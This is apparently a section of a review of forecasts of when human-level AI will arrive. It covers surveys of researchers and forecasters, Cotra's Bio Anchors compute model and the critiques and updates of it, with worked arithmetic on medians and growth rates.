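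Davidson deliberately left what AI systems can do out of the model, and meant its results as a starting point for people to revise using that evidence. People might reasonably raise the 8% estimate because machines have learned to write programs, or lower it because they have failed to learn from experience.

Muehlhauser expressed his own ignorance differently in the MIRI essay, where he called it unreasonable to be even 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Davidson's central figures give an 80% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never, so anyone who took them as a final forecast would almost certainly break the second half of that rule. Both men began by admitting that they did not know how to build human-level AI. Davidson then added an assumption about how often ambitious technical projects succeed, while Muehlhauser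 relied on a judgement about how much anyone could know. Not knowing the method is no reason by itself to expect human-level AI either soon or late, so the forecast date depends mainly on the assumption or judgement that the forecaster adds.

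## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Averaging many forecasts can reduce errors that come from personal assumptions, because one person's optimism may offset another's caution, but it doesn't remove errors that most forecasters share. If most of them habitually place human-level AI comfortably far in the future, a bigger survey will only measure that habit more precisely.

### Ninety-five published predictions

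Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such habits in published predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including 95 of when machines would have roughly human abilities. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, which he called its median estimate, so that they could be compared. If the author gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If the author gave a range, he used the midpoint. If the author gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used it unchanged, since the two kinds were about equally common. He decided case by case how to treat phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean either a range or a deadline.

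This procedure loses a lot of information because it reduces each prediction to one year, so a writer who was unsure across a whole century counts the same as one who was sure to within five years. If someone wrote that human-level AI would arrive between 2020 and 2100, Armstrong's rule gives 2060, whether the writer thought 2030 was by far the most likely year or had no idea. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He might have meant that the chance by then was even, or that it was close to certain, which would put his median before 2029. A machine might also pass for human in conversation while falling well short of people at other work.

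The experts' dates covered the whole range of possibilities and often differed by fifty years. Dates from journalists and other non-experts had much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement on tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, and nobody can practise dating the first human-level AI that way.

When experts disagree by fifty years, most of them must be badly wrong, whichever date turns out to be right. They could still know more than non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted that two groups can have the same spread of dates and differ in accuracy. Published predictions are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to publish a date.

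### Always thirty years away

According to an old joke known as Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, human-level AI is always thirty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested a version in which it is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. The usual explanation for such forecasts is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important, but the prediction can't be proved wrong until the researcher's career is nearly over.

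Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these showed a similar pattern in how far ahead they placed AI. Armstrong and Sotala thought it likely that recent forecasters were repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

A third of the dates in one ten-year span is a noticeable cluster, but "always" is an exaggeration because two thirds of the experts gave dates outside it. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks because there are only fifteen of them and they could not include very long forecasts. A forecast made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions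 where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away, since anyone who believes in a constant hazard rate should do so. Finding out whether researchers do this requires asking similar people the same question several years apart.

### Four rounds of the same question

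AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its latest report is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace and colleagues write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They used two such venues in 2022 and six from 2023 onwards. Their main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which they define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask respondents to assume that science continues without serious disruption, and to say when machines could do the work, even if nobody has put them to use.

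A second question is when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% for each question.

| Survey carried out | Respondents | Every task | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | about 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

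Between 2016 and 2024, these researchers' date for every task moved nineteen years earlier, whereas under Platt's law it would have moved later, from 2061 to 2069. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The change of venues may have contributed a little, but the date moved another five years earlier in 2024, when the venues stayed the same.

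An earlier poll shows how much the forecast depends on who answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked several groups of experts and reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. They first published the results in 2014, when the middle of the 2040 to 2050 range was about thirty years away, which fits Platt's law. But the larger group that AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave 2061, and that later date is not evidence that AI had become harder to build in the meantime.

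The 2042 figure comes from a December 2024 survey published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian financial newspaper, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It dropped several hundred replies from people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers were also 21 months old when published, so 2042 is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

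A low response rate can bias a survey if people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023, when about 15% of those invited took part, and found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. They could compare groups by traits such as career stage, but not by opinion, because they did not know what non-respondents thought.

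### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a whole distribution of arrival dates. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement.

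In the standard analysis, Grace and colleagues use gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. The ten-stage model in the previous section was one of these. For each respondent, they choose the gamma curve that passes closest to the three points. They then average all the curves year by year. If three respondents' curves give 10%, 30% and 80% by 2040, the combined forecast for 2040 is 40%. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

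A gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so it can't represent a chance that human-level AI never arrives. If a person thinks there is a 15% chance that human-level AI is impossible, the fitted curve still assigns that 15% to future dates. This changes the median little if the three points lie on both sides of it, but the curve can be badly wrong after the last point.

The 2016 results depend on the method used to summarise them. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first report by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent who was asked for a date gave 100 years for an even chance of automating all labour. The combined forecast was about 120 years. The difference comes partly from averaging the curves and partly from including people who answered the question in a different form.

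### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. It asked others for the probability that such intelligence would exist within a given number of years. The two forms of the question should produce the same curve, since someone who gives a 50% chance by 2056 should also name 2056 as the year for 50%.

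In the 2016 survey, two forms of the question produced different answers. Respondents asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of its arriving within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs. One possible reason for the difference is that people are reluctant to give a high probability to something strange happening by a particular date, but feel freer to name a date when the question supplies the probability. The combined forecasts average over both forms, which hides the disagreement and does not show which answer is closer to what researchers believe.

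The second framing effect is much larger. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116 (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. The gap had been over a century in 2022, and it was still 56 years in 2024, when the dates were 2042 and 2098.

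Portfolio reports that Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may explain some of it. People in the occupations group also first had to estimate when a few particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not, in which case the later date might be better informed. Or people might find it hard to imagine a world without jobs, and let that affect their answer about what machines could do.

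Whatever the reason, the median moved more when the question changed than it did over eight years of progress in AI. This makes it doubtful that most of these researchers had a median date before they were asked for one. Many may have had only loose expectations that fit many different probability distributions, and settled on a date under the influence of the question. If so, no better way of combining the answers will recover the researchers' true median.

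### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

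*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked, in April and May 2026, when artificial general intelligence would exist. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

People who quote 2050 often leave out that assumption. If an expert gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and an even chance by 2050 given that it comes before 2100, then the chance by 2050 is

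0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The expert's median without the assumption is therefore later than 2050. How much later depends on how the other 40% is spread over the second half of the century. If it is spread evenly, each year has 0.8%, and the total reaches 50% after another twelve or thirteen years, in the early 2060s. If the years just after 2050 are the most likely, the median is earlier. This is only a rough guide to the panel as a whole, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

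The definition makes the date later too. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Muehlhauser's definition required only the level of the median worker, in 95% of occupations. Because AGI here must master every such occupation, the date depends on the last one it masters. Suppose there were 100 of these occupations, each with a 99% chance of being within AI's reach by 2040. If these chances were independent, the chance for all 100 would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. They are not independent, since one general method could work for most of the occupations, but a few difficult ones could still delay the date by many years.

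The question also concerns what panellists will agree on, and forecasts of opinion are easy to misread. A comment below *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the correction of one such misreading. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The report first presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. But an expert who was sure the outcome would be ambiguous, and that about a quarter of colleagues would call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. Likewise, an expert who expects a long argument over whether a machine counts as AGI should give a later date for agreement than for the machine's arrival.

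### Looser definitions and earlier dates

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, avoids such arguments by listing tests. Its "weakly general AI" must be a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, score 90% on Winograd schemas, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Its "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and do very well on examinations in many subjects and on programming problems. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900.

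The stronger Metaculus system must be able to do physical tasks with a robot, which the institute's AGI does not have to do, but the Metaculus date is fifteen to eighteen years earlier. Passing a fixed list of tests is probably easier than doing every desk job in the economy, which would explain some of the difference. The rest may come from who answers, since volunteers on a forecasting website choose their own questions, and people who expect AI soon are probably more interested in these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises a similar concern about surveys of researchers, which may attract people who are optimistic about their own subject.

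Under an even looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. 22.3% said AGI exists now, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was around 2030. The sample is small, and respondents gave one date range instead of a probability.

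In the same survey, 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already exists or will within five years. At least 18% of the researchers must therefore have given both answers, which implies that they expect the breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened.

### The median of a divided group

In 2023, about half of individual respondents' median dates for automating all tasks or occupations fell between roughly 2045 and sometime after 2120. When people disagree this much, the group median may be a date that hardly any of them would choose.

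Suppose a group at the end of 2026 is split equally into two camps. Both assume a constant hazard rate, but the first camp's median arrival date is 2031 and the second's is 2086. The midpoint of these medians is 2059. Averaging the camps' probabilities year by year, as AI Impacts does, gives a median of about 2040, nineteen years earlier, from the same forecasts. The first camp gives arrival by 2040 a probability of 86% and the second gives it 15%, so neither considers it an even bet.

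Averaging the curves makes sense for a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right model. The average is then the reader's own distribution, and its median is a real median. But a reader who trusts researchers at the leading companies more, and knows that the survey reached too few of them, should give their answers more weight. A reader who thinks those researchers have commercial reasons for optimism should give them less. Surveying 1,580 people does not remove this difficulty, which also arises when averaging the distributions of a three-person committee.

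Experts also disagree about events that are easier to define than AGI. In 2025 the institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at around 30%. A median between these figures would be a poor guide to what either group expects.

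### The record on shorter questions

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but some of the same people also answer questions about the next few months or years. One set of questions is about the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a system completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026.

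| Group | Longest horizon expected by the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The forecasts in the two columns are hard to reconcile. If the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, it doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Experts could reasonably expect progress to slow down, and the medians for separate questions may come from different people. Still, the slowdown would have to begin almost as soon as the period covered by the first forecast ended. The superforecasters' date requires a much smaller slowdown.

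METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so some respondents had less information than others. In another 2026 report, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The successive AI Impacts surveys support the same conclusion. If a group's forecasts are well judged, new evidence should be about as likely to push its date back as to bring it forward. The date for every task came forward in all three of the later surveys. But three changes are few, and one large surprise, the success of language models after 2022, could explain most of the movement.

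If a panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, that is a reason to suspect that its date for human-level AI is also too late. It is weaker evidence about that date than about the next benchmark, because a system can finish longer and longer programming tasks while remaining bad at something that a single occupation requires. Correcting the panel's 2050 date by some number of years would require knowing how closely progress on benchmarks is related to progress towards human-level AI, and the short-range questions do not test that.

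## Open Philanthropy's 2050 estimate

Benchmarks show how fast AI is improving, but a forecaster also needs to estimate how far it has left to go. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to do this by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody would be able to afford it. Her median date was about 2050. Her report is known as "Bio Anchors" because she based her computation estimates on biology. It was still a draft when she discussed it in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, but it became one of the best-known AI forecasts of its time. Most people who argued about it treated her date as a forecast of AGI.

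### Six anchors and a budget

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would need, so Cotra looked for natural processes that had produced intelligence and estimated how much computation they had used. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes the six resulting "anchors" in a guide to her report.

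The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. Three more anchors assume an artificial neural network with about the processing power of a brain, and differ in how much data its trainers need to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This ranges from seconds of activity with a short horizon to possibly years with a long one. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million.

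Cotra also expected researchers to find ways to train the same system with less computation, but only up to a limit. Her figures appear in the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Median FLOP needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 3 × 10^29 |
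| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 10^36 |

The highest median for 2020 is ten trillion times the lowest, and each is the middle of a range. Cotra divided 90% of her weight among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Combining these gave her a curve showing the chance that any given amount of computation would be enough with 2020 methods. The curve shifts towards smaller amounts each year as software improves.

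Meanwhile, the amount of computation a project can afford grows, because computation gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. Cotra expected someone to spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2025, and spending to keep growing until the size of the economy limited it. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the height of that year's curve at the largest amount of computation anyone can afford.

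On the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the compute requirement halves ten times and reaches its lower limit by about 2040. After that, only cheaper hardware and bigger budgets can bring it within reach. To reach 3 × 10^31 FLOP by 2052, the largest training run would have to grow to 300 million times the size of GPT-3's, doubling about every fourteen months for 32 years.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The upper end of Cotra's 80% interval is therefore later than 2100. She also gives a tenth of the weight to the possibility that the anchors are too low, which delays the median. If that tenth adds nothing for decades, the median is the date when the six anchors alone give a 50/90, or about 56%, chance.

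### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long dialogue between himself and imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this before 2010, and they did in 2008. The imaginary Moravec also expects human-level AI by about 2010, and Yudkowsky asks why he was right about the hardware but wrong about the AI.

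Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on three things. The first is how much computing power is available, which has grown steadily enough to plot on a graph. The second is how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge, and we know almost nothing about this. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power reaches the amount required, which falls as knowledge grows. Someone who knows only how the available computing power is growing can predict that this will happen, but not when.

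He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if we knew the law was true, we could not predict the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky did not think it helped that Cotra used wide intervals and approached the problem from several directions. Averaging several estimates reduces error when they all measure something relevant, but he thought the brain's computation was no more relevant than its power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, however wide the interval around that figure. Brains and AI systems use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he expected the same to be true of computation.

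The report did allow for growing knowledge, through the halving times in the table. Yudkowsky replied that if software had improved at about that rate since 2006, it would have become about fifty times more efficient by 2021. Researchers should then be able to reproduce any 2021 AI system with 2006 methods and fifty times the computation. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

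A comparison of chess programs in the comments suggests why one rate may not be enough. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but hardware had improved by much more than a thousandfold, so by that measure hardware mattered more. For matching the best programs of 2015, however, software matters far more, because the old programs hardly improve however much computation they get. The value of a better algorithm depends on the level of performance one wants, and Cotra needed to know it for a level that no machine had reached.

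Readers of the dialogue objected that Moravec had not predicted human-level AI for 2010. In his book, he expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to match the brain by then and a thousand-dollar computer to match it by 2030. He put human equivalence about forty years away, or around 2028. If the readers are right, Yudkowsky's main example of a failed forecast has not failed yet.

Yudkowsky also claims both that Cotra's estimate is worthless and that its date is too late. His imaginary opponents object that if the estimate is irrelevant, he can't know in which direction it is wrong. He partly concedes the point and separates the two claims. He thinks the biological method provides very little evidence about the date, and he has other reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

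### Bounds and inputs

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra had never made, such as that the first transformative system would be a huge neural network trained by the methods of 2020. She had argued that once someone can afford to build a transformative system that way, somebody will plausibly have built one that way or more cheaply. This makes her date a soft upper limit, an idea Karnofsky developed in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

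Cotra nevertheless offered her date as a rough central estimate rather than a limit, because she thought other omissions pushed the opposite way. In the short run, missing data, safety testing or regulation could delay a system that someone could already afford to train, so she expected the model's probabilities for dates like 2025 to be too high. By 2075 researchers would probably have found some other route, so she expected its probabilities for such dates to be too low. She thought it unclear which effect was larger and left the estimate unchanged. The 2050 median therefore depends on both the calculation and a judgement that two sets of unmodelled considerations roughly cancel.

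Karnofsky's own median was around 2060, about forty years away. He knew several people who had interpreted the same analysis and had medians of fifteen years or less. He accepted that anyone who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology would find nothing in the report to change their mind. He recommended it mainly to people whose instinct was that AI was far off. This is a much more modest use than dating AI to 2050, and Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against it.

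As for the 20 watts, Karnofsky said he would take an analysis of power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had begun to match insects when it used about as much power as an insect. He believed computation had that kind of record. On this view, the comparison with the brain is relevant because of this observed pattern, and only while the pattern holds.

In a comment on the dialogue, Carl Shulman argued that AI progress comes from computing power, researchers' work and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few, so hardware had probably contributed more. He thought forecasters should model all three but pay most attention to the one that changes most. He added that forecasts based on inputs do relatively well by the standards of technology forecasting.

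Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a fixed number of researchers keep accumulating ideas, so slow growth in their numbers doesn't make knowledge unimportant. She asked whether any amount of computation would let a chatbot like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, match GPT-3.

Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm makes good use of extra computation only up to a point, and that researchers usually find a better one when they reach it. On this view, nobody could scale Eliza up to GPT-3, but the best available system would still improve smoothly with computation. Kosoy asked why the relationship between computation and performance should stay the same across completely different algorithms. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence beyond the past record, and a forecast for 2050 may have to rely on algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

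### Should doubt move the median later?

Yudkowsky also used the dialogue to answer people who thought he should move towards Cotra's date simply because he might be wrong. A character called Humbali makes their argument. Someone who expects AGI early puts more probability on each of the next few years than someone who spreads it over a century. Humbali says the early forecast is therefore more confident, so anyone who doubts it should spread their probability more widely, which makes the median later.

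Humbali measures confidence by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution is spread. For a set of possible dates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 32 years, the entropy is 5 bits and the median is 16 years away. If the probability is spread evenly over 64 years instead, the entropy is 6 bits and the median is 32 years away. In this example, Humbali is right that more entropy goes with a later median.

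Yudkowsky replies with the example of someone whose median is 50,000 years away. Humans have gone about 50,000 years without building AGI, so a person who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about as long again. If they spread their probability evenly over the next 100,000 years, their distribution has nearly 17 bits of entropy, but it gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Humbali admits that he would call anyone overconfident who claimed to be 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in that time.

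Both descriptions are correct, because entropy depends on how the possibilities are divided. This person is extremely uncertain about the exact year, but their distribution has an entropy of only 0.08 bits when the possibilities are divided into "within a thousand years" and "later". Someone who thinks those two equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI this century cares about this kind of division into two periods, not the division into single years.

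Humbali's argument also has no stopping point, because spreading probability evenly over more years always raises the entropy. A person who kept following his advice would push the median back for ever. Humbali stops at about thirty years because that seems reasonable to him, so his date comes from his own judgement.

A better way to allow for a model being wrong is to ask what would be true if it were. Suppose a forecaster's model has a constant hazard rate and a median ten years away, and she gives it a 70% chance of being right. If the alternative is a similar model with a median of forty years, her overall median rises to about fourteen years. If the alternative has a median of three years, her overall median falls to just under seven. The same 30% doubt can therefore make her median later or earlier, depending on what she thinks the alternative is.

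A more sensible version of Humbali's argument remains. If most well-informed people expect AGI later than you do, and you have no reason to trust your judgement over theirs, your median should move later. Yudkowsky thought he did have such a reason, but he still pushed his own expectations back a little because events had tended to happen more slowly than he guessed. That kind of record is a good reason to move an estimate in a particular direction. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have moved their date earlier each time, so the same reasoning would move it earlier still.

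### Where the forecast went wrong

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. By then he thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. He wanted to know which of her assumptions had failed.

He thought most of them had held up. AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, and Cotra had predicted fairly accurately how much they would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her big mistake was underestimating progress in software. She had expected training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but according to figures from Epoch AI they had become about 200% more efficient each year.

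Effective computation is the amount of computation available, adjusted for how efficiently researchers can use it. A 2025 review by John Crox found that it had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. Davidson, who wrote the report on semi-informative priors, had published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023. Changing the annual growth factor for software efficiency from 1.3 to 3.0 raises the expected 3.6 to about 8.3, so this parameter explains most of the error. Some of the rest came from longer training runs, which the model did not include.

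Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system had halved about every sixteen months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halving times of two to three and a half years, partly because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow test.

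An improvement of 200% a year means halving about every seven and a half months. On a logarithmic scale, the 68% figure she started from accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap between 30% and 200%, and her adjustment accounts for the rest. Alexander explains the first part by the choice of task. Image recognition at the 2012 level had become easy and offered few further savings, while frontier tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. The chess comparison showed a similar effect.

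The medium-horizon anchor gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In 2020 it required 300 billion times as much computation as GPT-3, so with effective computation growing by a factor g each year, the gap closes after

log(3 × 10^11) / log(g)

years.

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (as forecast) | 21 | 2041 |
| 8.3 (software corrected) | 12 | 2032 |
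| 10.7 (as measured) | 11 | 2031 |

Cotra's median was later than the first of these dates partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly as it approached the limits of the economy. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's fuller model gives 2030. But these dates assume that software keeps improving without limit. Cotra capped that improvement at a thousandfold for this anchor, and software that improves threefold every year would reach the cap in a little over six years. If progress then came only from hardware and spending, at their recent pace, the gap would close in about 2035.

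None of these dates has arrived, so only Cotra's inputs can be tested so far, not her median. Software progress in the early 2020s was faster than she had estimated. No one yet knows whether 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods is anywhere near enough for transformative AI. One commenter on *Contradict my take* still puts transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, at around 2045.

The failure is relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint about wide intervals. Cotra's anchors covered thirteen orders of magnitude, but she gave software progress and the price of computation single values. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, criticised this some years before Alexander did, saying that it made the model overconfident. The forecast allowed for less than the range of anchors suggests. It left out most of the uncertainty about the parameter that failed, and gave only a 10% chance of arrival by 2031.

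Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky had expected AGI to come sooner because either existing methods would work quickly or researchers would find new ones before 2050. In 2021 he suspected that the GPT design would level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. Alexander says that existing methods have so far continued to work and no new approach has replaced them.

A critic replied that Alexander had overlooked such a change. Since 2024, developers have improved their systems by letting them compute for longer while answering a question. Earlier GPT models each took about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4. The critic concluded that much recent progress came from something Cotra had not modelled. Alexander had considered the change and thought it too small to matter on a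 scale of many orders of magnitude. Another participant added that letting systems compute for longer soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far developers can take this approach.

The critic objected more broadly to the evolution anchor. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematode worms, which suggested to the critic that the process behind the estimates was no longer connected to the problem. Alexander replied that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. This is a good defence of the median but a poor one of the interval, because the extreme anchors help determine how much probability falls on very early and very late dates.

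A market analyst in the same discussion described being asked in 2015 to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. The analyst found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the published report gave no figure. Instead, it set out possible developments and how a company could respond to each.

### What Open Philanthropy believed

In *Contradict my take*, posted no later than 22 December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that before ChatGPT Open Philanthropy's position had centred on Cotra's thirty-year median, and that any leaders who disagreed mostly expected later dates. He believed that this view and a low estimate of the risk from AI had controlled its grants. Staff had told him in person that Cotra's report was representative. He asked readers to correct him, but said that internal debate would not count as evidence. He wanted to know whether anyone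 who expected earlier dates had been able to direct substantial funding.

Some replies supported part of his account, including one from a researcher who had worked at a group Open Philanthropy funded and knew something of its unpublished views. He agreed that, if you had to ascribe a belief to the organisation in about 2020, the median would be around thirty years away, though this would omit a lot of detail, including several quite different dates.

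| Source | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's report (2020) | about 2050 |
| Davidson's report on semi-informative priors (2021) | after 2100 |
| Karnofsky's own view (November 2021) | about 2060 |
| Davidson's update of Cotra's model (2023) | 2043 |
| Many staff before ChatGPT, according to one commenter | less than 30 years away |

Davidson's update came out two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on it said that its basic argument had been in place since December 2021. This is evidence that people at Open Philanthropy were developing a case for earlier dates before ChatGPT made such dates respectable, though it doesn't show that the case influenced any grants.

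The strongest challenge came from a commenter who appears to be the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He thought that most of Open Philanthropy's safety funding had been aimed at scenarios where AI arrived in less than thirty years, because many staff believed they could do more good in those scenarios. He said its grants would have been very different if it had planned only for AI more than thirty years away and a risk below 10%. He also doubted that it made sense to talk about what an organisation with so many staff and stakeholders "believed".

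Another commenter, evidently Karnofsky, said he had spent considerable time between 2016 and 2022 on what the organisation should do if AI were ten, five or three years away. In 2021 he had thought the chance of AI arriving by 2036 was at least 10%, and he considered anything from 10% to 50% enough to justify urgent action. By the time of the exchange, he thought it more than 50% likely to arrive by about 2031. He also objected to judging decisions by the accuracy of a forecast, since some plans work well across many possible dates.

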